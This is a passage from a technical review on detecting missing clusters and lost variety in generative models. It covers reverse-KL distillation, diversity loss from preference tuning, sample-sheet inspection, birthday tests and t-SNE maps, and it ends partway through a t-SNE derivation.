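Diffusion models are slow, so developers often use distillation, which trains a one-step generator (the student) to imitate a diffusion model (the teacher). Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, trained the student partly by minimising reverse KL, which penalises a missing cluster only lightly.

The score's weak dependence on cluster weights makes this worse. The gradient of reverse KL at each student sample is the difference between the student's score and the teacher's. If the student has dropped a distant cluster but copied the others well, the two scores are nearly equal wherever it has samples. The gradient moves the student usefully towards the missing cluster only at higher noise levels, where that cluster overlaps with the rest. The student also generates in one pass, so it faces the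 steepness limit that the teacher avoided.

To protect variety, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues added a second loss that trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output for particular noise inputs. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, FID was 2.62 with this loss and 5.61 without it, although part of that difference may reflect image quality rather than variety. A follow-up from the group, *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation* (2024), attributes much of the instability to the network that estimates the student's score, which lagged behind the student. Updating that network more often made the second loss unnecessary, so the objective was only part of the problem.

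Xu measured the effect of reverse KL more directly, by using it to train normalising flows on a mixture of eight Gaussians, with a formula for the density in place of a teacher. Some of the flows covered only two clusters and had a missing mass of 0.78 to 0.87.

### Preference tuning in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, then tune it, often with human ratings of its answers, to respond in ways people prefer. The tuned model is no longer meant to match its training data. One aim of tuning is to remove false or abusive answers, so lost variety is a failure only if the missing answers were as good as the ones that remain.

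A common form of preference tuning maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The best tuned model gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. If two answers have the same reward, tuning should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human ratings upset this balance because people tend to prefer familiar text. The paper models this preference as an extra reward of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which raises the original probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the power is 6, so two equally good answers that started at 60% and 40% would end up at 92% and 8%. The researchers found that, among answers judged equally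 correct, raters did favour those with higher probability under a base model.

They also measured the diversity of creative writing at successive stages of training Tulu 3, an openly released language model. After preference tuning, ordinary prompting retained only 24% of the base model's diversity. Asking the same model for several answers with their probabilities retained 67%. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, but asking directly for one answer rarely brought it out.

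*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Different models also converge on similar answers. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The study mainly compares finished models with each other, so shared training data may explain some of the similarity.

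## What looking at the samples can show

The oldest check on a generator is to look at a sheet of its samples, such as a grid of 64 images. This works well for faults in the samples themselves. If one image makes up 10% of the output, about six copies should appear on the sheet. If 5% of the samples are blends of two clusters, the sheet has a 96% chance of including at least one. The viewer still has to recognise the blend, which is easy when a bird is merged with a cat but harder with two faces, because the result may look like an ordinary face.

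A sheet of samples shows much less about what is missing. The first section compared two generators, each with a missing mass of 0.4. The one that bridges clusters would put about 26 strange images on a sheet of 64, while the one that drops a cluster would fill the sheet with convincing images, so most viewers would prefer it. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that dropping modes generally makes samples look better, because the model can concentrate on a few common modes.

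Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, gave the extreme example of a lookup table that stores training images and returns one of them each time. Its samples look perfect, but it has learned nothing about the rest of the distribution. They also argued that viewers can't tell when a model produces only a small fraction of all plausible images, because nobody can look at more than a tiny share of them.

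Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, point out that maximum likelihood discourages dropping clusters, so better samples from a model trained that way meant a better fit. Better samples from a GAN don't necessarily mean a better fit, because a GAN can improve its samples by giving up variety. Researchers still judged GANs by looking at samples. According to *TequilaGAN* (2018), they reported seeing no mode collapse on visual inspection, while people who used their published code often complained of it.

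### How many samples it takes

Suppose a cluster holds a share $w$ of the data and a generator reproduces the data perfectly. Each sample misses the cluster with probability $1-w$, so the chance that all $n$ samples miss it is

$$(1-w)^n.$$

If a cluster makes up 1% of the data, a perfect model still has a 53% chance of producing a sheet of 64 samples with none from that cluster. To have a 95% chance of including the cluster, a sheet needs at least $\log 0.05/\log(1-w)$ samples, where $w$ is the cluster's share of the data. For small clusters, this is about $3/w$.

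| Cluster's share of the data | Chance that a perfect model's sheet of 64 lacks it | Samples needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 59 |
| 1% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

So if a 1% cluster is missing from 64 samples, that is weak evidence that the generator has dropped it. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the generator was perfect or had dropped the cluster should now put the probability that it dropped the cluster at about 66%. After 299 samples without the cluster, that probability would be 95%.

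A sheet of samples is more likely to miss clusters when the data has many small ones. With 100 equal clusters, a sheet of 64 samples from a perfect generator misses 53 of them on average, and it takes about 750 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. Zhong, Mo and colleagues note in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) that a generator may also neglect these infrequent clusters.

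Finding a cluster on the sheet shows that the model hasn't dropped it completely, but the model may still produce it too rarely. A cluster that should get 10% of the samples and gets only 1% will still appear on 47% of sheets. Detecting wrong proportions requires counts and a formal test.

### Selection and expectations

This arithmetic assumes random samples, but people often choose which ones to show. Picking the best-looking samples hides blends, and picking varied ones hides wrong proportions. If a generator puts only 0.1% of its samples in a cluster, someone who draws 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one from that cluster to display. A sheet of samples is therefore useful evidence only if the samples are random and the viewer knows how many there are.

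The viewer also has to know what should be there. Most people would notice that a sheet of digits has no 4s, but few would notice that all the sevens lack a crossbar. Li and Malik add that human memory is too limited to compare a sheet with the variety of a whole training set. It helps to place the generated sheet next to a sheet of the same number of real examples, chosen at random. The real sheet also shows how many clusters a sheet from a perfect model would be expected to miss.

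### How well people judge variety

In recent studies, people judge which of two sets of images is more varied. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, first tested whether people can do this reliably. They built pairs of image sets with a right answer fixed in advance. If raters were judging diversity of colour, for example, apples in several colours should count as more diverse than different fruits that were all red. Raters could also answer that the sets were equally diverse or that they couldn't tell.

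| Instructions to raters | Accuracy, sets of four | Accuracy, sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute not named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Attribute named, raters count its values first | – | 77.9% |

The low scores in the first row show that "which is more diverse?" has no single answer until someone specifies the attribute, not that people can't see variety. Someone who isn't told to look at colour can reasonably call the set of different fruits more diverse. The drop from 82.5% to 53.3% looks more like a limit on perception, since the raters knew what to look for and only the number of images changed, from four to eight. A sheet of 64 images is presumably even harder to judge.

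Raters can undercount the kinds of object in a set when some look alike. In one set meant to contain eight kinds of chair, every rater counted only three or four, because the metal, iron and aluminium ones were hard to tell apart.

Many studies still don't specify which attribute people should compare. *It's Never Too Late* (2026), which proposes a way to make diffusion models' outputs more varied, showed people two grids of four images and asked "which grid of images has higher variety?" Their answers may be enough to detect a large overall difference, but not to identify which kind of variety changed. By contrast, *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) asked 25 people to pick the image whose faces looked less alike. Their choices agreed well with similarity scores from a face-recognition model.

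Exact repeats strongly affect these judgements. *PLDiv* (2026) examines human diversity ratings for sets of ten texts written by language models. In the story-completion task, 58.1% of the sets contained exact duplicates, and the ratings closely followed the number of unique stories.

Albuquerque and colleagues then compared five image generators. They told raters which attribute to judge and had them count its variants in each set of images before comparing the sets. They collected 24,591 annotations, including the pilot, and agreement between raters was high. But both sets in each comparison came from generators, so the results rank the models by variety without showing whether any of them matches real images. A model could rank first by producing too many rare variants.

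### The birthday test

People are good at spotting duplicates, which can help estimate how many different images a generator produces. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, drew a batch of $s$ samples, used an automatic similarity measure to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates. They repeated this with new batches. If batches of size $s$ often contain a duplicate, the generator can probably produce about $s^2$ different images.

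The reasoning is the same as in the birthday paradox. Suppose the generator produces $N$ distinct images, all equally often. The second sample differs from the first with probability $1 - 1/N$, the third differs from both with probability $1 - 2/N$, and so on. The chance of no duplicate in the whole batch is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{s-1}{N}\right) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{s(s-1)}{2N}\right).$$

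The exponent is the number of pairs in the batch divided by $N$. For 23 people and 365 birthdays it is 253/365, or 0.69, which makes the chance of a shared birthday one half. Setting that chance to one half and solving for $N$ gives $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$, so $s^2$ is the right order of magnitude for $N$. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) uses the same approximation to check whether programs meant to sample solutions uniformly actually do so.

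Arora and Zhang applied the test to GANs of the time trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that it could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces. A mixture of three such GANs did no better. For ALI, a GAN trained together with an encoder, duplicates were as frequent only in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The training images closest to the duplicates were clearly different pictures, so the GANs weren't simply memorising.

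On CIFAR-10 they tested a stronger GAN that generates each class on request. Half of the batches contained a duplicate at these sizes:

| Classes | Batch size | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 2,500 |

The estimate for automobiles and frogs is below the 6,000 images that the dataset has for each class.

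These results also bear on the earlier theorem that a small discriminator can't detect a generator with a limited number of distinct outputs. In what they called a crude first test, Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator and found that the squared batch size grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

#### Weaknesses of the test

The derivation assumes that the generator produces all its images equally often. Arora and Zhang described a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous range of images. A batch of 20 would then contain a duplicate 61% of the time, which suggests that the generator can produce only 400 different images. The frequency of duplicates depends on the probability that two random samples match. *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) studies the estimator that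 divides the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs. This estimates a kind of entropy instead of the number of possible outcomes.

In large batches, even slight unevenness in how often a model produces each face can make duplicates common. If DCGAN produced one face 0.42% of the time, half of all batches of 400 would contain at least two copies of it, however varied the other faces were. Arora and Zhang also reported that the chance of a duplicate rose to 90% in batches of 640. By rough calculation, one overproduced face would raise it to only about 75%, and a set of equally likely faces to about 83%, so a single overproduced face is probably not the explanation. Arora and Zhang argue that such unevenness is itself a failure of training, which is fair, but it is a different failure from producing few distinct faces.

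The estimate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. CelebA's photographs show about 11,000 people, so if each person appeared equally often, a random batch of 400 real photographs would contain about seven pairs showing the same person. The test therefore gives a sensible answer only if the judge requires nearly identical pictures. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) estimates how many different people the GAN StyleGAN3 can depict, using a face-recognition system with an adjustable threshold for treating two faces as the same person. The estimate falls from 1.43 million if the system may confuse 0.1% of pairs of different people to 17,960 if it may confuse 1%, and to 562 if it may confuse 10%.

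Having a person check the flagged pairs prevents false matches, but the person never sees duplicates that the similarity measure fails to flag. Arora and Zhang therefore treated their estimates as upper bounds. The test also needs clear samples. They couldn't tell whether two faces from a VAE were the same because the images were too blurry. For a GAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. These corrupted images made up about 5% of the output.

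The test's most serious limitation for finding missing clusters is that it doesn't compare the samples with real data. A generator that omits every 4 but produces highly varied versions of the other digits would pass. The test is much better at detecting collapse within a cluster, but even then it should also be run on real examples, because some real clusters contain many near-duplicates.

### Comparing what appears in real and generated images

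Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for what was missing by comparing 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones. A segmentation network labelled every pixel with one of 336 object types, and the team compared the average area that each type covered. They found these shortages in GANs that were leading models then:

| Generator | Scenes | Objects it produced too little of |
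|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | Bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | People, cars, fences |
| Progressive GAN | Kitchens | Chairs, stove exhausts |
| Progressive GAN | Living rooms | Coffee tables, ottomans |

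They also summarised each bedroom model's differences in a single number, which was 428 for the Wasserstein GAN, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6, so StyleGAN's shortages were small but larger than sampling error.

A shortage of labelled pixels could mean that the GAN rendered people so badly that the network failed to recognise them. To test this, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the GAN could produce. The whole GAN can't produce anything that those layers can't. The method reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so large errors on real photographs suggested a limit of the GAN rather than a failure of the search. Large human figures were missing from the reconstructions rather than distorted, and the rest of the scene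 looked normal. A viewer would therefore be unlikely to notice the problem on a sheet of samples, since a church with nobody in front of it looks realistic.

The GAN omitted people more than fountains, even though people were more common in the church photographs, so rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions. But object types aren't the same as clusters. Scenes with and without people may belong to one dense region, in which case omitting people is a form of within-cluster collapse.

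The method can only find shortages of objects on its list of 336. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the list with 32,000 visual concepts that a network learned from image features without human labels. They took 10,000 captioned images, generated new images from the same captions with four older text-to-image diffusion models, and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the real and generated images. The models produced too few bird feeders, DVD discs and blank white areas on documents, and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have the largest errors. Some of these gaps may have occurred because the models didn't follow the captions, rather than because they had lost variety in general. The comparison would also miss concepts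 that the image features don't represent well, and 10,000 images may be too few to measure the rarest ones.

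## How t-SNE maps real and generated samples together

A t-SNE map shows each sample as a dot on a page, with similar samples close together, so a viewer can look for groups of real samples that have no generated ones among them. Unlike in a comparison of object types, the viewer doesn't need a list of things to look for. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) as a variation on an earlier method.

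### From distances to neighbours

The algorithm starts with $n$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each of them a list of numbers. It centres a Gaussian on each sample $x_i$ and uses it to give every other sample $x_j$ a probability,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_j - x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(-\|x_k - x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

This is the chance of picking $x_j$ if we choose one neighbour for $x_i$ at random, favouring close samples. Each sample has its own width $\sigma_i$, which depends on a setting called perplexity. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the method, the algorithm searches for the width at which

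$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If $k$ neighbours share the probability equally, the perplexity $2^{H_i}$ is exactly $k$, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with non-negligible probability. It is commonly set between 5 and 50.

Suppose a sample has four others around it, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6. Three different widths give these neighbour probabilities:

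| Width | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.180 | 0.015 | 0.00000002 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.484 | 0.332 | 0.178 | 0.006 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.331 | 0.301 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 3.7 |

For a perplexity of 3, the search would find a width of about 2.2. If all the distances were ten times as large, it would find a width of about 22 and the probabilities would be the same, so the map does not show the overall scale of the data.

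The probabilities aren't symmetric, because $x_i$ and $x_j$ usually have different widths. The algorithm averages the two directions,

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n},$$

which makes the values for all ordered pairs sum to 1. Since the probabilities $p_{j|i}$ around any one sample also sum to 1, the $p_{ij}$ for that sample add up to at least $1/2n$. Even a stray sample far from everything else therefore has some neighbours pulling on it.

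### From neighbours to a map

Each sample $x_i$ has a dot $y_i$ on the map. The similarity of two dots is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l}(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

This formula comes from a t-distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The heavy tails help because a two-dimensional map has less room than a high-dimensional space. Ten clusters can all be the same distance from each other in nine dimensions, but only three can in two dimensions. With a Gaussian of width 1, a pair with a hundredth of the greatest possible similarity would be about 3 units apart on the map. With the t-distribution, the pair is about 10 units apart, which leaves more room between groups and reduces crowding in the middle.

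The algorithm then moves the dots to make the two sets of similarities match, by minimising the KL divergence

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The sum gives most weight to pairs that are close in the original data. Separating true neighbours therefore costs a lot, while putting two unrelated samples side by side costs little. The gradient for one dot is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j \frac{(p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}.$$

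Gradient descent moves the dot in the opposite direction. Two dots attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other if it is smaller. Most programs begin with early exaggeration, a phase in which they multiply every $p_{ij}$ by a constant so that neighbours gather into tight groups.

The loss has many local minima, and the dots usually start at random positions, so two runs on the same data can give different maps. *Demonstrating the Evolution of GANs through t-SNE* (2021) names perplexity and the number of iterations as two important settings. It also describes the common first step of reducing the data to 30 or 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This suppresses noise and speeds up the computation.

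### Making a fair comparison

To compare a generator with its data, we need to pool the real and generated samples before running t-SNE. The algorithm positions only the samples it receives and produces no rule for placing new ones. Its loss depends only on distances between dots, so rotating or flipping a map doesn't change the loss. Separate runs can also arrange the clusters differently. The 4s might be at the top left of one map and the bottom right of another. If we map the real and generated digits separately and lay one map over the other, the overlaps and gaps are meaningless.

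The pool should contain equal numbers of real and generated samples. A perfect generator would then give every group about as many generated dots as real ones, which is easy to check by eye. The sample size also has to suit the perplexity. With 5,000 samples of each kind, a cluster with 1% of the data contributes about 50 real dots. If the generator has dropped that cluster, each of these dots has only about 49 others near it, so at a perplexity of 50 its Gaussian must widen to reach other clusters. The map may then attach the missing cluster to one of its neighbours. A lower perplexity or a larger sample avoids this.

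The choice of feature space matters just as much, because it determines which samples count as similar. Two photographs of the same dog can be far apart in pixels if the dog has moved, and features from a pretrained network usually capture their similarity better. But features trained to separate real from generated images are unsuitable for checking coverage. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) trains a network to find such features for faces and maps them with t-SNE. After one pass through the data, when the network is still close to its random starting point, the real and generated faces are mixed together. By the 25th pass, they form separate curved shapes. *EmbeddGAN* notes that the network is trained to produce this separation. The separation would probably appear even if the generator covered every cluster, as long as its images had some detectable flaw.

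It helps to colour the same map twice, once by origin (real or generated) and once by class. A classifier can supply the class of each generated sample. Drawing the dots in random order keeps one colour from hiding another.

The comparison also needs a control map, made with the same settings from two random halves of the real data, with one half labelled as generated. Each half should be as large as the real set in the main comparison. The control map shows how uneven the colours would look for a perfect generator. For example, a cluster with 50 dots from one half could easily have 40 or 60 from the other. Repeating both maps from several random starts shows which features of the layout are stable.

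### What each failure should look like

The first section compared two generators, each with a missing mass of 0.4, on data with three clusters. With 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples, the expected numbers of dots are:

| | Largest cluster | Middle cluster | Smallest cluster | Between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Generator that drops a cluster | 4,500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
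| Generator that bridges | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |

Mode dropping is the easiest failure to see, because the smallest cluster would appear as 1,000 real dots with no generated ones. Wrong proportions are harder to judge, because the viewer has to compare the mix of colours. In the middle cluster, for example, three quarters of the dots would be real instead of half.

Bridging should produce generated dots with few real neighbours. These dots may or may not form a band between two groups. If there are many similar blends, t-SNE may draw them as a separate group. If there are only a few, they may end up on the edge of the nearest real cluster, because t-SNE pulls even stray samples towards their neighbours.

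In within-cluster collapse, real dots spread over a whole group while generated dots fill only part of it or form tight clumps. If the generated samples are nearly identical, their nearest neighbours are all other generated samples, so they too can form a separate group. A patch of purely generated dots could come from bridging, collapse within a cluster, or an artefact that all the generated images share. Comparing some images in the patch with the nearest real ones should help to identify the cause.

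### A map of generated digits without real ones

Li and colleagues used t-SNE maps as evidence that several common generators miss clusters in their data. Their own method, the variational diffusion autoencoder (VDAE), is meant to avoid choosing the number of clusters in advance. It learns a random walk between neighbouring examples and, despite its name, isn't a diffusion model in the usual sense. To generate samples, it starts from training examples, and at each step it encodes the current example, adds noise to the latent vector and decodes the result. In their experiments, the walk took fewer than ten steps.

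The VDAE paper compares its model with a Wasserstein GAN, a β-VAE (a VAE whose divergence term has an adjustable weight) and a spherical VAE, whose latent vectors lie on a sphere. Its appendix contains t-SNE plots of images that the models generated after training on MNIST. According to the caption, the VAE, GAN and spherical VAE samples "have a unimodal distribution that does not capture the clustered structure" of the digits. The VDAE samples form clear clusters and, according to the same caption, the method does not generate from regions with little training data.

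The appendix has similar plots for two other datasets. For the Frey faces, which come from a video, Li and colleagues wrote that the VAE and GAN images were compelling but missed the geometric structure of the data, while the VDAE captured a linear structure. For COIL-20, which shows rotating objects, they mapped 360 generated images. They concluded that the other models' samples copy the shape of the latent distribution because of prior mismatch, while the VDAE's samples follow the shape of the data.

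The MNIST plots are weak evidence for this conclusion. The paper describes them as plots of generated images and doesn't mention plotting real digits. It gives neither the perplexity nor the number of samples, and it doesn't say whether samples from the different models were plotted in the same map. Real MNIST digits usually form clear groups under t-SNE, but too few samples or too high a perplexity can blur them. Without real digits on the map, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the generators.

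"Unimodal" in the caption could also describe different failures. A single cloud containing all ten digits would suggest bridging, while a cloud containing only 1s would mean the generator had dropped nine digits.

The numbers in the paper don't match the plots well. Li and colleagues measured the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances among generated samples with the distances among real ones. It is low if the two sets have a similar shape. They also measured how much each generator stretches or compresses distances between nearby latent vectors, where 1 means no distortion. The results on MNIST were:

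| | Wasserstein GAN | β-VAE | Spherical VAE | VDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov–Wasserstein distance, mean of five runs | 3.6 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Median distortion | 1.9 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |

On MNIST, the GAN matched the shape of the data best by a wide margin, and the VDAE did about as badly as the spherical VAE. The VDAE had the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein distance on all six other datasets. Yet the caption contrasts the VDAE's clear clusters with the GAN's single cloud on MNIST.

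Li and colleagues attributed the GAN's low distortion to mode collapse, which lets a GAN concentrate on part of the data, but they gave no count of samples per digit. If the GAN had kept only three digits in equal shares, two random samples would show the same digit a third of the time instead of a tenth, which should raise the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because two images of the same digit can differ by nearly as many pixels as images of different digits, so the measure may not be very sensitive to clusters.

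The VDAE also had an advantage in this comparison because it started from real digits, while the VAE and the GAN started from random noise. Another figure in the paper shows that, after a short walk, the VDAE's samples stay approximately within the cluster of the starting digit. If the starting digits came from all ten classes, the samples would form ten clusters in about the right proportions, whether or not the model had learned anything about those proportions.

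Li and colleagues' experiment on two-dimensional data is better evidence because it doesn't rely on t-SNE. The data had nine well-separated clusters, and the VDAE put far fewer samples in the gaps than a GAN from an earlier paper did, which supports their claim that the VDAE avoids bridging. It is plausible that the VAE bridges clusters on MNIST, since Salmona and colleagues found that a VAE generated samples between real 3s and 7s. The GAN they tested did not, which makes the claim about the GAN more doubtful.

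### Maps that include the real data

*Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016) is an early example of putting real and generated samples on the same map. Im, Ma and colleagues trained several GANs at once and swapped the discriminators between them, so that a generator couldn't succeed by fooling only one. For both CIFAR-10 and a set of church photographs, they then mapped real images together with samples from an ordinary GAN and from a GAN trained with swapping. Because all three groups shared a map, a viewer could compare how much each generator's samples overlapped with the real images.

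They judged that samples from the new method overlapped "slightly better" with the data, but hesitated to draw strong conclusions. Their caution was reasonable, since they didn't report a comparison of real images with other real images, which would have shown how much overlap to expect. They also reported Inception Scores, but for MNIST instead of the datasets on the maps. Swapping raised the score from 6.36 to 6.59 for one type of GAN and from 6.77 to 6.85 for another, and the second difference was within the reported error.

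The clearest evidence came from two-dimensional data with 15 clusters, which could be plotted directly. With all 600 training points, the ordinary GAN and the new method both matched the data. With only 100 points, the ordinary GAN dropped clusters, but the new method seemed not to.

*Generative Reconstruction of Spatiotemporal Wall-Pressure in Turbulent Boundary Layers via Patchwise Latent Diffusion* (Fan, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) uses joint maps to check a model of the pressure that turbulent flow exerts on a wall. The model compresses each pressure pattern into latent vectors and generates new vectors by diffusion. For three flow conditions, Fan and colleagues mapped the generated vectors together with reference vectors from a detailed simulation.

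In the simplest condition, the reference vectors formed one diffuse cloud, and so did the generated ones. In the other two, the reference vectors formed several clusters, and the generated vectors fell into the same clusters with small shifts. A single cloud of generated vectors is therefore evidence that the model missed clusters only if the real data form several clusters on the same map.

Fan and colleagues say they use t-SNE only for a qualitative check of coverage and don't interpret the distances quantitatively. They also conclude that the model hasn't memorised its data, because the generated vectors differ from the reference vectors. But the reference vectors came from a later part of the simulation than the training data. A copy of a training example would also differ from them, so the map can't rule out memorisation.

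### When generation starts from real data

In *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI*, Bao, Trousil and colleagues (2025) published a t-SNE map that looks like a textbook case of unimodal coverage. They turned each malicious program into a vector of 104 numbers based on its instructions, and trained a GAN, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty and a diffusion model on these vectors. The map shows one malware family at a perplexity of 50. The 1,095 real samples formed a ring of separate clusters. The diffusion samples followed the ring, while the samples from both GANs formed large groups in the middle.

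Bao and colleagues concluded that the GANs approximated all the samples at once instead of following the separate clusters. The map suggests that the GAN samples are more like each other than like the real ones, but checking whether they lie between the real clusters in the original 104 dimensions would require measuring distances there. The researchers chose this family for its unusual shape, so it may not be typical of the 25 families in the dataset.

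The diffusion model had the same kind of advantage as the VDAE. Bao and colleagues found that it recreated the samples poorly when they used the full noising process. They therefore took real samples, added noise for only half the usual number of steps, and had the model remove it. They wrote that a vector is 96% noise after half the steps. If that figure is the weight on the noise, $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ in the earlier formula, the weight on the real sample is still $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$. That could be enough to show which cluster the sample came from. The ring of diffusion samples may therefore partly reflect the real samples the model started from.

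Their other tests, which don't measure coverage directly, show a much smaller difference between the diffusion model and the Wasserstein GAN than the t-SNE map does. They trained classifiers to tell real samples from generated ones and reported the results for four other families. The F1 score, which would be about 0.5 if a classifier couldn't tell the difference, ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for both models. They also compared the cosine similarity between real and generated samples with the similarity of the real data to itself, a kind of control that the t-SNE map lacks. Averaged over families, the diffusion model's median was within 0.035 of this baseline and the Wasserstein GAN's was within 0.046.

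*Preserving Temporal Dynamics in Time Series Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses real data during generation. It adds a correction step to GANs that generate time series, accepting or rejecting each new value depending on how common the resulting change is in the real series. This step can also use the real value at the same point in time, so some of the improvement on a t-SNE map could come directly from the real series.

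They made t-SNE maps of real and generated series before and after the correction and reported much better overlap afterwards. For one GAN, trained on simulated chaotic data, they described noticeable deviations from the real data before the correction. But a classifier trained to tell that GAN's series from real ones was only 51.3% accurate before the correction and 50.4% accurate after it. Either the map exaggerated a small difference or the classifier failed to detect a real one.

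The turbulence model also used real data, since sensor readings, a description of the average flow, or both guided its samples. This is legitimate, and real data are available in many applications. A good map then shows that the method can produce varied samples near the real ones it received, but not that it would find the clusters without them. One way to test this is to start every sample from the same real cluster and check whether any generated samples land in other clusters on the map.

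## What a t-SNE map cannot establish

Data with clear clusters provably produce separate islands in a t-SNE map under certain conditions. Reasoning from the map back to the data is much less secure, but viewers have to do this when they use a map of generated samples to judge a model. They usually take separate islands as a sign that the model keeps clusters apart, and a single cloud as a sign that it doesn't.

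### When clusters are sure to appear

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, proved that during early exaggeration, the opening phase of the algorithm, the dots of a well-defined cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball. Two clusters could contract into the same place, although this is extremely unlikely if the dots start at random positions.

In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that the clusters also stay apart. They call a cluster visible if, apart from a few strays, each of its dots is at least twice as far from any outside dot as from any dot in its own cluster. With high probability, early exaggeration makes every cluster visible if the clusters are roughly round and far enough apart. For Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to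 be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, even though a typical sample is about $d^{1/2}$ from its own centre. In 10,000 dimensions, these distances are 10 and 100, so t-SNE can separate clusters that a random flat projection would merge.

Both results describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, when the multiplier grows in proportion to the number of samples. In practice the multiplier is usually 12, and the algorithm then runs for many more steps without it. In experiments in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026), the map changed a great deal during those later steps.

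In one test, 1,000 points lay on two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. The final t-SNE map separated the caps, but the arrangement of dots within each cap showed almost nothing about where the points were on the sphere. A map can therefore separate clusters correctly and still not reliably show whether a model has collapsed within one.

### Different data, same map

Bergam and colleagues showed that the map contains no reliable information about how strongly the data are clustered. Suppose we add the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of samples. Writing $d_{ij}$ for the original distance, the neighbour probabilities become

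$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

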